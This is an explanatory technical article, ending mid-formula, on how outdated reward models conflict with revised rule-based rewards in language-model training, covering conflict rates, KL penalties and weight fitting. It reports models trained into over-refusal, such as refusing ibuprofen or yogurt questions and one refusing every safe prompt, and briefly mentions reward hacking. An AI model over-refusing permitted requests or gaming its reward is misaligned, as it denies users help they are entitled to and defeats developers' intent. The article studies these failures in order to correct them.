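# Conflicts between old reward models and revised behavior rules in training language models

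## How reward models and rule-based terms are used together

Companies build chat assistants in two broad stages. First, a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Then, in post-training, developers train it to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. In much of post-training, the model writes replies, a scorer gives each reply a number, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely.

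Developers now often use two kinds of scorer together. The older kind is a reward model, a separate network fitted to people's judgments about which of two replies is better. The newer kind checks a reply against behavior rules, the developer's written statement of how the model should respond, usually with another language model as grader. Developers revise these rules from time to time and can do so by rewriting a sentence, but the judgments used to fit the reward model stay the same. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* gives this as one reason for scoring against rules, since feedback already collected may be out of date after a change in safety policy.

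A reward model and a rule-based grader can score replies differently after a developer revises its rules. Suppose a user asks how much ibuprofen an adult may take in a day. Under the earlier rules, labelers (the people the developer pays to compare replies) preferred a reply that politely declined and referred the user to a doctor. The revised rules call for giving the dose with a short caution. The old reward model, which dates from the earlier period, gives the declining reply the higher score, while the grader, which applies the new rules, gives the higher score to the reply with the dose. Training adds the two scores together. This example is invented, but a real chatbot has had a rule similar to the earlier one. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot whose 23 rules included one against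 giving medical advice. Sparrow was supposed to suggest asking a doctor, though it could discuss general medical questions.

### Training on a score

Reinforcement learning uses this scoring in a loop. The algorithm draws a prompt, and the language model being trained writes one or more replies. A scorer gives each reply a single number, the reward. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make replies with better-than-expected rewards more probable and the others less so. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), the model writes 16 replies to each prompt, and the algorithm compares each reward with the average of the 16. Only differences between the rewards for the same prompt affect training, so adding ten points to all 16 would change nothing.

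Without some restraint this loop tends to overshoot, because the model drifts toward odd replies that happen to score well. Developers therefore charge a penalty for moving away from the starting point. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, the quantity that training maximizes is, leaving aside an optional extra term,

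reward(x, y) − β · log( p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the reply, p is the probability that the model now gives that reply, p₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the model's own replies is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If training has made a reply ten times as likely, the penalty on that reply is 2.3 times β. A reply that the starting model almost never wrote therefore needs a large advantage in reward before training makes it common. If the starting model declined nearly every request like the ibuprofen question, the penalty alone favors declining.

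### How a reward model learns from comparisons

People are poor at giving replies consistent marks out of ten and somewhat better at picking the better of two, so reward models learn from comparisons. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt, and every ranking broke down into pairs. The usual way to turn pairs into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It treats each reply as having a hidden strength r, and the chance that a labeler prefers reply A to reply B as

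P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The difference inside the brackets is the score gap, which is how far apart one signal scores two replies to the same prompt. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Fitting the network minimizes −log σ(gap) over all the pairs, where the gap is the score of the reply labelers chose minus the score of the one they rejected. This loss is 1.31 when the network scores the rejected reply one point higher, and 0.13 when it scores the chosen reply two points higher.

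The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that only the differences between reward model scores are meaningful, because adding the same constant to every score leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. A score of 4.2 therefore means nothing on its own, but a gap of 2 between two responses predicts how strongly past labelers would have favored the higher-scoring one. These predictions are noisy. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models trained on some of those labelers' choices predicted the others' choices about 70% of the time.

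Developers steer labelers' choices through the instructions they give them. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes telling contractors to reward refusals for certain classes of prompt. An earlier rule about medication would get into a reward model the same way. The instruction affects the labelers' choices, which in turn affect the scores, but the finished network holds no copy of the instruction that a developer could find and delete.

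### How a rule becomes a number

A rule term is the part of the reward that comes from checking a reply against the current behavior rules. The most detailed public account of how to build one is OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024). It breaks the rules into propositions, which are yes/no statements about a reply, such as "it contains a short apology", "it judges the user" or "it states that the model cannot comply". For each proposition, a grader, itself a language model, reads the conversation, a written description of the rules and some examples, then answers only "yes" or "no". Mu and colleagues use the probability that the grader assigns to "yes" as a score, which they call a feature. They split the task up because language models classify one narrow thing more accurately than they rate a reply against all the rules at once.

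Some broader features estimate the probability that a reply belongs to a given class. Mu and colleagues use five classes, ranging from "ideal" replies through acceptable but clumsy ones to those with disallowed content, and estimate the probability of each class by multiplying the probabilities of its propositions. A prompt that the model should answer has 18 features in total.

The revised medication rule would need perhaps three propositions, namely that the reply gives the requested information, that it contains a caution, and that it refuses. On 518 replies that the researchers had labeled by hand, their largest grader judged comparable propositions correctly 83%, 99% and 98% of the time, respectively. Judging whether an answer is complete and accurate is harder than spotting a refusal. Accuracy also depended heavily on the grader's size, averaging 94% over all the propositions for the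 largest model, 75% for the next size down and 44% for the smallest.

### The combined reward

Put together, the two signals make the combined reward, the single number that training uses:

R_total(x, y) = R_old(x, y) + Σ wᵢ · φᵢ(x, y)

R_old is the reward model's score, φᵢ is the i-th feature, and wᵢ is the weight the formula multiplies that feature by. A positive weight rewards the feature and a negative weight penalizes it. Mu and colleagues fit the weights to ranked example replies, with the reward model's scores included in the sum, instead of choosing them by hand.

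R_old stays in the formula alongside the new rules because nobody can write down everything that makes a reply good. Baldo and colleagues note that a written checklist rewards only what its writers thought to include. OpenAI describes making the rule term just strong enough to enforce the safety rules and leaving the reward model to score matters such as writing style. This arrangement is sensible as long as the reward model's scores don't depend on the behavior the rules cover. But an old reward model may have learned to give higher scores to replies that decline medication questions, and its single score combines that preference with its assessment of style.

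### Where the combination came from

DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow is an early example. Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind trained preference reward models on comparisons and a separate rule model to estimate the probability that Sparrow had followed a given rule. Human raters provided the training data for both, including more than 14,000 conversations in which people tried to make Sparrow break a rule. The reward was the preference score plus the average rule score, minus a small penalty for length and a large one for bad formatting, with a KL penalty of strength 0.2. Because the preference and rule scores had different ranges, the researchers rescaled each by its running mean and standard deviation before adding them.

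The two signals conflicted even then. Training Sparrow on preferences alone made people like its replies much more, but it also made the model break more rules. Training on the combined reward reduced violations overall, but not for every rule, and the rule against medical advice was among those that did not improve. One explanation Glaese and colleagues offer is that many of the people supplying preferences had never worked with the rules and may have picked rule-breaking replies without knowing it.

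OpenAI used a similar scheme for GPT-4, with GPT-4 itself grading each reply by answering multiple-choice questions about it. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* mentions in a single sentence that the team rewrote some conflicting training data for the reward model and computed weights for the rule-based terms large enough to overcome the reward model's unwanted preferences. The problem had therefore appeared in a commercial system by 2023, although the report does not measure it. Mu and colleagues describe the method more fully in a 2024 study, and OpenAI has used rule-based rewards since the GPT-4 launch.

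Scoring against written criteria has since become common. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists nineteen methods in one table, most of them from 2026, and gives the weighted sum of criterion scores as the basic formula. Many of these methods use no preference reward model, but others combine one with written criteria. Baldo and colleagues start from a reward model's score and subtract half a point for every penalty that a grader finds the reply has triggered, while another language model writes new penalties as training goes on. These rules are added after the reward model and are meant to contradict it. In their counseling task, the reward model favored replies that open with "Okay", and a language model trained on it alone came to open about 60% of its replies that way.

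### The OpenAI study and its measures

Mu and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a direct test of an old reward model under new rules. They wrote a simplified set of behavior rules for four areas (erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm). Each prompt calls for one of three responses: a brief, non-judgmental refusal, a gentler refusal for people in distress, or compliance. They used 5,871 of about 6,700 safety-related prompts for training and the rest for testing. The rule term needed human labels for only 518 replies, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions.

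The main comparison is between three models. The first was trained only on helpfulness data, which contained no unsafe requests. The second was also trained on human safety data, for which experienced annotators rated four replies per prompt from 1 to 7. The third was trained with the helpfulness reward model plus the rule term, so its R_old had no safety training that could contradict the rules. Variants of the study used other reward models as R_old, including one trained on outdated safety data.

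The trained models came in several sizes, including Large, which is comparable in size to GPT-4, and Medium, which took about 0.5% as much computing effort as Large. The variants, including the outdated-data one, were trained only at Medium size, but with Large reward models and graders. Results vary a good deal after reinforcement learning, so each figure is an average over five checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from near the end of training.

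Four measures recur:

- *Not unsafe* is the share of replies with no disallowed content.
- *Not over-refusing* is the share of prompts deserving an answer that the model does not refuse. A model that still declined ibuprofen questions under the new rules would lose points here.
- *Refusal style* is the share of prompts calling for a brief refusal that get one in the ideal form.
- *F1* combines the first two as 2ab / (a + b), so a model that refuses everything scores zero however safe it is.

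The automatic evaluation uses 1,338 prompts that were not in the training set, but it reuses the propositions from training. It leaves out the fitted weights and converts each probability to a yes or no. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that a mistake the grader makes in training can still recur in the evaluation and go unnoticed. They added other checks for the three main Large models, including a blind evaluation by researchers on the team. The Medium variants have only the automatic scores.

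| F1 score | Large, human judges | Large, automatic | Medium, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 95.8 | 92.1 | 89.9 |
| With human safety data | 91.7 | 91.1 | 85.7 |
| With the rule term | 97.1 | 94.4 | 94.1 |

The model trained with the rule term scores highest in every column. Its lead over the helpfulness-only model is 1.3 points with human judges, where the standard errors are 0.7 and 0.8, and 4.2 points for the Medium models on the automatic test. The ordering is fairly reliable, but the size of the advantage is less certain, and it is largest on the automatic test, which uses the same grader as training.

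In the appendix table of raw Medium results, the columns for "not over-refusing" and "not unsafe" appear to be swapped in some rows. As labeled, the table shows the model with human safety data almost never over-refusing and being unsafe a quarter of the time, the reverse of what the paper's text and the Large results show. The text also reports that adding the rule term to that model's reward model cut over-refusals by 16 points, which matches the table only if the two columns are swapped. However, the two reinforcement-learning rows for outdated safety data match the text as printed. The reliable figures are F1, refusal style and the changes stated in the paper's text, because F1 is the same in either column order and refusal style has its own column.

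## What counts as a conflict between the two signals

Training compares replies to the same prompt, so whether the old reward model and the rule term conflict is a question about a pair of replies. Take a prompt x and two replies, A and B, and work out each signal's score gap:

gap_old = R_old(x, A) − R_old(x, B)

gap_rule = R_rule(x, A) − R_rule(x, B)

R_rule is the weighted sum of rule features in the combined reward. The signals conflict on this pair when one signal's gap is positive and the other's is negative. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same test, calling a pair conflicting when its reward differences have opposite signs for at least two goals.

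Here are invented scores for four replies to the ibuprofen question, after the developer has revised the medication rule:

| Reply | Old reward model | Rule term |
|---|---|---|
| Dose with a short caution (ideal) | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Dose without a caution | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Polite refusal | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Refusal that scolds the user | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The two signals conflict over the ideal reply and the polite refusal, where the old gap is −1.5 and the rule gap is +2.5. Both rank the ideal reply above the scolding refusal. The same reply can therefore belong to both a conflicting pair and an agreeing one, and "the reward model conflicts with the new rule" is shorthand for the two signals ranking many pairs in opposite orders.

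Doubling every score from the rule term does not change which reply it ranks higher. Whether a conflict exists therefore does not depend on the weight the developer gives the rule term as a whole, though that weight does affect whether the ideal reply wins. Changing the weights of individual features can create or remove a conflict, because it can change which reply the rule term ranks higher.

Some conflict is nearly unavoidable. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when raising one reward can never lower another. Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom never reverses the owner's ranking of two cleaning plans. A reward that counts only the attic does, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.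 This example covers only fixed plans. When a system can also choose at random among behaviors, as a language model does when it samples replies, Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards always conflict somewhere unless they rank everything identically or one of them is constant. One reversed pair is therefore weak evidence of trouble. The frequency and size of reversals matter more, as does whether the model being trained would ever write the replies in question.

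### Cases that resemble a conflict

In the table, the old reward model assigns 1.0 to a reply that states the dose, with or without a caution. Perhaps labelers never compared two such replies, so the model learned nothing about cautions. The old gap is zero, so the rule term alone ranks the pair, and the old reward does not conflict with the part of the new rule that requires a caution. *GD2PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a method for training on several rewards at once, likewise treats a signal of exactly zero as neutral.

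Mu and colleagues found a real case in which one signal gave no ranking. For each prompt that called for a brief refusal, they generated a perfect refusal, two poor ones (judgmental or illogical, for example) and a reply with the disallowed content. Because base scores vary from prompt to prompt, they subtracted the perfect refusal's score from the other three and plotted histograms of the results. The helpfulness reward model did not separate perfect refusals, poor refusals and disallowed content at all. With the rule term added, the scores ranked the three kinds of reply correctly.

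Even when the histograms overlap, the reward model still gives the four replies to any one prompt different scores, and more or less by chance it will rank some poor reply above the perfect one. Two unrelated signals disagree on about half of all pairs, so a developer who counts only the signs of the gaps could mistake the lack of a preference for a severe conflict. In a real conflict the reversals run in a consistent direction, as when the old reward model scores refusals above answers on one medication question after another.

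A trade-off between two goals is harder to distinguish from a conflict, because the two signals also rank replies in opposite orders. Suppose the old reward model gives short replies higher scores, and the revised rule asks for a caution, which makes the reply longer. The developer still wants both brevity and caution, so the old score still helps to find the right balance. By contrast, the developer has withdrawn the preference for declining, so any influence it keeps on the ibuprofen question is a mistake. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) similarly distinguishes trade-offs among legitimate goals from constraints, such as safety or legality, that override another goal instead of competing with it.

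A developer cannot tell from the scores alone which of these they are looking at, because the difference lies in what the developer now wants. A useful check is to look for a third reply that scores higher than both originals on both signals. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method based on this idea. Models write replies, criticize and revise them, and keep only those that score above both originals on every goal. On BeaverTails, a dataset of safety questions, this raised helpfulness scores by an average of 2.1 and harmlessness scores by 3.0 over earlier methods. For the caution, such a reply is easy to imagine, since a brief answer can include a six-word warning. For the outdated rule, no such reply exists as long as the old score really depends on declining, because a reply cannot both decline and give the dose.

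Both signals are noisy, so they can disagree by accident. Even OpenAI's largest grader made mistakes, so it would sometimes mark down a correct ibuprofen dose. Software can also make an error one step earlier, when it decides which rule applies to a prompt. When the automatic labels in the OpenAI study marked a prompt as deserving an answer, the human labels matched 85% of the time, compared with 90% for brief refusals and 96% for gentler ones. If a prompt is wrongly labeled as deserving an answer, the rule term penalizes a refusal that the rules call for, and an old reward model that scores the refusal higher is right.

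Accidental reversals tend to disappear under a closer check, such as regrading the pairs with a larger grader or having a person read a sample of them. Vu and colleagues tested a cruder remedy, which is to drop every reversed pair as noise. Their method picks the comparisons from which a model should learn most, and they ran it on three open models and three datasets that score replies on two to five goals. A variant that skipped conflicting pairs and used the same labeling budget on others produced a lower average reward in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Without the filter, conflicting pairs made up 50–60% of the picks on a safety dataset, 29–44% on a dataset called UltraFeedback and 58–80% on one called HelpSteer. The method tends to choose such pairs, so these shares overstate how common they are. Reward models supplied all the labels, so human inconsistency, the usual reason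 for distrusting a reversed pair, had little effect on the results.

### A conflict with no change of rules

A reward model can contradict the rules even if nobody has revised them. In the OpenAI study, annotators who knew the current rules well rated the safety data, and the first reward model trained on their ratings still contradicted those rules. The language model that OpenAI trained against it had a perfect safety score but refused every prompt in the evaluation that it should have answered.

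Mu and colleagues traced the failure to an imbalance in the examples. They had told annotators to collect varied replies to each prompt, but not how many of the safe prompts should include a refusal for them to rate poorly. Only a third of the safe prompts did, so refusals appeared in the data as good examples three times as often as bad ones. The safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, but the imbalance was still enough to cause the failure.

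To repair the data, the researchers replaced one of the weaker replies to each safe prompt with a refusal from a hand-made list of about 50. The next model no longer refused everything, but it was still more cautious than the others. Human judges found that the Large version answered 85% of the prompts that deserved an answer, compared with 98% for the model trained only on helpfulness data.

On safe prompts, the faulty reward model gave refusals and answers almost the same average score. This is closer to a tie than to a reversal, though refusals presumably scored higher on some prompts and answers on others. Mu and colleagues say that this made the reward easier to exploit. A likely reason is that a short refusal scored well on safe and unsafe prompts alike, while an answer could score very badly on unsafe ones. A small average gap on safe prompts therefore does not guarantee good behavior.

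The same could happen with the ibuprofen question. If most of the refusals labelers saw were replies to questions about misusing drugs, and they rated those refusals highly, the reward model could learn to score a refusal highly on any question about drugs, even though no rule ever told the chatbot to decline the ibuprofen question.

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, found a similar fault in a public reward model for harmlessness. Language models trained to weigh harmlessness heavily began refusing questions such as what the health benefits of yogurt are, and the reward model scored those refusals highly. A second harmlessness reward model, not used in training, scored them low. The fault did not show on BeaverTails, where the prompts are harmful and refusing is correct, so a developer who tests an old reward model only on dangerous requests would miss it.

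### Measuring conflict before training

Both signals can score any text, so a developer can look for conflicts before training. This requires a fixed set of prompts that the revised rule covers, several replies to each prompt, and a score from each signal for every reply.

The choice of replies to compare matters a good deal. Lee and colleagues used replies from the starting model, which has the advantage of testing replies the model really writes. But if the starting model declines nearly every medication question, nearly all of its replies will be refusals, and comparing refusals reveals little about a rule that requires giving the dose. Mu and colleagues avoided this problem by generating replies to specification, so that each prompt had an ideal reply and several flawed ones. A sensible test set would include both the starting model's own replies and replies generated to specification.

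The conflict rate is the share of pairs, excluding ties, on which the two gaps have opposite signs. Of the six pairs in the ibuprofen table, one is a tie and two of the other five are reversed, so the conflict rate is 40%. Lee and colleagues report the complement, the share of pairs that two reward models put in the same order. The models for harmlessness and helpfulness agreed on 26% of pairs in each of two dialogue datasets, so they disagreed on about three in four. The models for the quality and faithfulness of summaries agreed on 44%, close to the 50% that unrelated scores would produce.

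A rate counts a reversal of 0.01 the same as a reversal of 3, so the size of the gaps needs reporting too. Liu and colleagues offer a convenient ratio. Adapted to two score gaps, it is

| gap_old + gap_rule | / ( |gap_old| + |gap_rule| )

The ratio equals 1 when the gaps have the same sign and 0 when they cancel exactly. For the ideal reply and the polite refusal it is 1.0 / 4.0, or 0.25, so three quarters of the combined signal is lost. Liu and colleagues apply their version to single replies, comparing each signal's score with the average for the prompt. Unlike the sign test, the ratio changes with the weight on the rule term.

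Mu and colleagues use a third measure, the error rate, which is the percentage of comparisons between the ideal reply and another reply in which the other reply scores higher. The order of two flawed replies doesn't count. Unlike the conflict rate, which doesn't assume either signal is correct, the error rate is measured against the current rules. It can be calculated for the old reward model alone or for the combined reward.

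In the table, the error rate changes while the conflict rate stays at 40%. The old reward model alone ranks the polite refusal above the ideal reply, which is one error in three comparisons. In the combined reward, the ideal reply scores 4.0 and the refusal 3.0, so the error rate is zero. If the developer halves the weight on the rule term, the ideal reply scores 2.5 and the refusal 2.75, and the error rate returns to one in three.

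The error rate also shows when a grader is weak. On prompts that the model should answer, Mu and colleagues measured an error rate of 1.5% with their largest grader, 5.4% with the next size down and 33% with the smallest. The test needs little data, since about 300 prompts per category, with four replies each, were enough to fit weights with a low error rate. It could probably also have caught the reward model that led to constant refusals. OpenAI discovered that fault only after a full training run, but scoring one refusal and one good answer for each safe prompt would have shown that the two were nearly tied.

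### How well the conflict rate predicts the outcome

No published study has checked whether the conflict rate of an outdated reward model predicts what training will do. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with two goals that are both still wanted. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, define the preference-pair conflict rate as how often the two goals favor different replies, counting only pairs with a clear winner on both goals. They then trained language models for helpfulness and a second goal, balanced by a weight between 0 and 1, and checked which weights improved both goals over the starting model.

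| Dataset and second goal | Conflict rate | Weights at which both goals improved |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer, correctness | 2.7% | all |
| HelpSteer, coherence | 6.7% | all |
| HelpSteer, complexity | 20.2% | 2 of 5 |
| HelpSteer, longer replies | 22.6% | 1 of 6 |
| HelpSteer, shorter replies | 77.4% | none |
| UltraFeedback, instruction-following | 16.4% | none |
| UltraFeedback, honesty | 18.1% | none |
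| UltraFeedback, truthfulness | 19.2% | none |

The conflict rate predicts the outcome well on HelpSteer, where people assigned the scores, but not on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 assigned them. All three UltraFeedback pairs conflict less often than helpfulness and complexity do, yet every trained model scored below the starting model on the second goal.

Long, repetitive replies may explain this. The UltraFeedback models wrote up to about 970 words, and in the worst cases more than 95% of their replies repeated some run of four tokens (words or parts of words). When Tsoi and Dönmez regenerated the replies with a constraint on repetition, scores on both goals rose by 0.10 to 0.15. Scores for honesty and instruction-following were then higher than the starting model's at every weight, but those for truthfulness still fell short. The new replies differed in wording and content as well as length,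 so the cause is not settled. Across both datasets, the rate is informative below 7% or above 75%, but between 16% and 23% the results varied too much for it to be of much use on its own.

Tsoi and Dönmez also trained the reward model for the second goal on only the pairs where the goals agree, or only the pairs where they conflict. The starting model for instruction-following on UltraFeedback scored 0.432 on helpfulness and 0.509 on instruction-following. With a weight of 0.1 on helpfulness, the reward model trained on agreeing pairs led to scores of 0.451 and 0.475, and the one trained on conflicting pairs led to 0.412 and 0.511. The conflicting pairs moved the model toward instruction-following and lowered its helpfulness, but the shifts are small. Reply length also changed a great deal, averaging 676 words after the agreeing pairs and 212 after the conflicting ones.

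The same experiment with shorter replies on HelpSteer is easy to misread because the set that Tsoi and Dönmez label "conflict" holds the pairs on which brevity and helpfulness agree. They sorted the pairs as if longer were better and then trained for brevity. Using that set, again at a weight of 0.1, helpfulness rose from 0.621 to 0.691 and verbosity stayed at 0.42. Using the pairs on which brevity and helpfulness oppose each other, verbosity fell to 0.305, but helpfulness also fell, to 0.581. The two sets differ in size, and each result comes from a single training run, so Tsoi and Dönmez draw no causal conclusion from the comparison.

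Li and colleagues ran a better-controlled test. They drew training sets of equal size in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs conflicted, and results on both goals got worse as the share rose. At 90%, one of their two training methods barely improved on the untrained model. With fewer conflicts, however, the models could cover only a narrower range of balances between the goals. This fits with what Vu and colleagues found when they dropped conflicting pairs altogether. In ordinary datasets, Li and colleagues found conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness in 54% of BeaverTails pairs, and conflicts in 12% to 18% of HelpSteer pairs, depending on how many goals they included.

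A conflict rate measured before training also goes out of date, because the model writes different replies as it learns. During training, Liu and colleagues tracked the share of replies whose rewards pointed in opposite directions. When they trained models to call software tools correctly and to reason at length, the share fell quickly for some models and persisted or peaked later for others. When they trained for helpfulness and safety, conflicts continued throughout. A developer who wants a current figure has to score new samples during training.

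## How the weights decide which signal wins

When the old reward model and the rule term rank two replies in opposite order, the result of training depends on the size of each one's score gap, the weight on the rule term, and the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A short calculation combines these factors.

### The calculation for two replies

Suppose the model being trained can respond to the ibuprofen question in only two ways, by answering or by declining. Let p be the probability that it answers, and p₀ the probability that the starting model answered. Training maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL penalty:

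p · R(answer) + (1 − p) · R(decline) − β · [ p · log(p / p₀) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p) / (1 − p₀)) ]

At the best value of p, a small change in either direction gains nothing. Setting the derivative to zero gives

log( p / (1 − p) ) = log( p₀ / (1 − p₀) ) + ( R(answer) − R(decline) ) / β

The left side is the log-odds of answering, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of answering to the chance of declining. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance of answering, log-odds of 2 mean 88%, and log-odds of −2 mean 12%.

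R is the combined reward, so the difference R(answer) − R(decline) has two parts. Write G_rule for how much higher the rule feature is when the model answers, G_old for how much higher the old reward model scores declining, and w for the written weight, the number that multiplies the rule feature in the formula. Both gaps are positive in a conflict, and

log-odds of answering = starting log-odds + ( w · G_rule − G_old ) / β

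The formula holds for any two replies, even though real models choose among a vast number of them. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalizing language models, derives the general solution, in which each reply's trained probability is its starting probability times exp(R/β), divided by a constant that is the same for every reply to the prompt. The constant cancels when one reply's probability is divided by another's, and *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) states the resulting identity between reward gaps and probability ratios. Other replies can still matter, since a reply that falls between the two may score higher than either.

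The following numbers are illustrative. The old reward model scores declining 2 and answering 0, and the rule feature is 1 for answering and 0 for declining. With β = 0.5 and a starting model that answers half the time, the results are:

| Written weight w | Combined reward for answering minus declining | Log-odds of answering | Chance of answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −2 | 12% |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
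| 3 | +1 | +2 | 88% |

The switch comes at w = 2, where the rule term exactly offsets the old gap. If the old gap were 4 on another medication question, a weight of 3 would still be too small, and the model would answer only 12% of the time. The same weight can therefore favor the new rule on one prompt and the old preference on a similar one.

The penalty strength β determines how sharp the switch is. With β = 0.1, the model answers 27% of the time at w = 1.9, 73% at w = 2.1, and practically always at w = 3. With β = 2, it answers only 62% of the time at w = 3.

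A model that usually declines at the start also needs a larger w than one that starts at even odds. If the starting model declined 99% of the time, its log-odds of answering were about −4.6, and with β = 0.5 the w at which it answers half the time rises from 2 to 4.3. At w = 3 it would answer about 7% of the time, even though answering has the higher combined reward. This is one reason to change the starting model before reinforcement learning begins. Mu and colleagues did so by first training it to imitate the ideal replies they had generated. When they skipped this step and kept the rule term, the model's refusal-style score was 61.7% instead of 76.7%, and it more often refused requests it should have answered.

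The formula gives the result of unlimited training with exact scores. Actual training stops earlier and works from samples, so the percentages show only the direction and rough shape of the effect.

### Fitting the weights to one reward model

A developer who knew every old gap could simply choose a large enough w. Mu and colleagues automate this by fitting the weights to ranked example replies. For each pair in which the current rules rank one reply above the other, they compute a hinge loss, and they minimize the average over all pairs:

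max( 0, 1 + R_total(worse reply) − R_total(better reply) )

The loss is zero when the better reply leads by at least 1. Otherwise, it equals the amount by which the lead falls short of 1. In the ibuprofen example, the better reply scores w and the worse one scores 2, so the loss is max(0, 3 − w). It reaches zero at w = 3, which is the old gap of 2 plus the margin of 1. For the prompt with an old gap of 4, the loss reaches zero at w = 5.

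On its own, the hinge loss would allow any weight above those values, including 500. Mu and colleagues therefore add weight decay, a pull toward zero, with a strength of 0.05. This brings the weight back to 3 in the one-prompt example, but it can also leave the weight too low for rare prompts. Suppose 90% of the pairs have an old gap of 2 and 10% have a gap of 4. Above w = 3, only the rare pairs still push the weight up, with a force of 0.1, while the decay pulls it down with a force of at least 0.05 × 3 = 0.15. The weight stays at 3, and the old preference wins on the 10% of prompts with the larger gap. To guard against this, Mu and colleagues chose the largest decay that did not raise the error rate on held-out pairs, which works if those pairs include enough of the difficult prompts.

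The old reward model's scores are part of R_total, so the fitted weights suit only that reward model. If a developer replaced it with one whose scores were twice as spread out, the old gap of 2 would become 4, and the fitted weight of 3 would be too small. There are only about 20 weights, so refitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

The fitted weights can still fail for two reasons. First, the hinge loss does not include β, so a lead of 1 could mean an 88% chance of the right reply or a 62% chance, depending on the penalty. Second, the weights are fitted to prepared replies, and training can produce different ones. If the model being trained finds a style of declining that the old reward model scores at 3.5 instead of 2, a weight of 3 is no longer enough.

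### OpenAI's test of hand-set weights

Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand instead of fitting them. They gave ideal replies a weight of 1, acceptable but clumsy ones 1/3, unacceptable or illogical ones −1/3, and disallowed content −1. They trained one Medium model with these weights and another with ten times these weights. The table also includes a run that started from a model trained on the same ideal replies but used only the helpfulness reward model.

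| Reward during reinforcement learning | Refusal style | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward model alone | 0.0% | 92.3 |
| With unit weights | 2.9% | 93.1 |
| With weights ten times larger | 67.5% | 92.9 |
| With fitted weights | 76.7% | 94.1 |

Before reinforcement learning, the model trained to imitate ideal replies produced an ideal brief refusal on 56.2% of the prompts that called for one. Training against the helpfulness reward model alone eliminated these ideal refusals, and unit weights barely slowed the loss. With unit weights, an ideal refusal scores only 4/3 of a point higher than a judgmental one in the rule term. The loss probably continued because the reward model's scores differed by more than that among the refusals the model was writing.

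This is surprising because the same reward model showed no average preference between good and bad refusals among the prepared replies. But those replies were a fixed set, while reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores highest, and the refusals it found were not the short, neutral kind that the rules require. The old gap that matters in training is the gap to the best-scoring reply the model can find, which a test on prepared replies can underestimate.

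F1 hardly changed across the four runs, and the differences are about one to two times their standard errors. F1 counts only unsafe replies and over-refusals, so a developer looking only at F1 would have judged the unit weights good enough. Developers therefore have to measure a weight's effect on the specific behavior that the revised rule changes. According to Mu and colleagues, hand-set weights generally led to more over-refusal than fitted ones, though they could also make the model safer.

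### Scale, spread and coverage

In these runs, a tenfold change in the written weight was enough to go from almost no effect to a strong one, and the formula alone could not have shown in advance which weights would be large. A written weight is meaningful only relative to the other signals. A signal's effective weight is its influence on training after accounting for its scale, its spread and any normalization.

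A rule feature is a probability, so it can add at most its weight w to the reward, while a reward model's score has no upper limit. A signal with a wider range can unintentionally outweigh the others. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) describes training agents on a verifiable reward plus an unbounded bonus for changes in the agent's beliefs. Without rescaling, the bonus produced large, often negative updates that could dominate the verifiable reward and destabilize training.

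How to rescale a signal depends on whether it has known limits. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines rubric scores with an overall mark out of ten, which is easily divided by ten so that everything runs from 0 to 1. For the unbounded bonus, squeezing the values into a fixed range with a smooth curve removed useful differences and led to noticeably worse training than cutting off the negative values. A developer who squashes an old reward model's scores this way risks losing its judgment of style along with its outdated preference.

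Spread matters because training compares replies to the same prompt. If the starting model answers medication questions 1% of the time and writes 16 replies to each, all 16 replies decline for about 85% of the questions. The "answers" feature is then 0 for all of them, so it doesn't affect the comparison, whatever its weight. The old reward model still ranks the 16 refusals, so training makes the language model better at declining in the way past labelers liked.

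Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, made the role of spread precise for Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm. GRPO samples a group of replies to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation (SD), a measure of spread. The result is the reply's advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability. For very large groups, they prove that the correlation between signal i and the advantage is

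( variance of signal i + its covariances with the other signals ) / ( SD of signal i × SD of the total )

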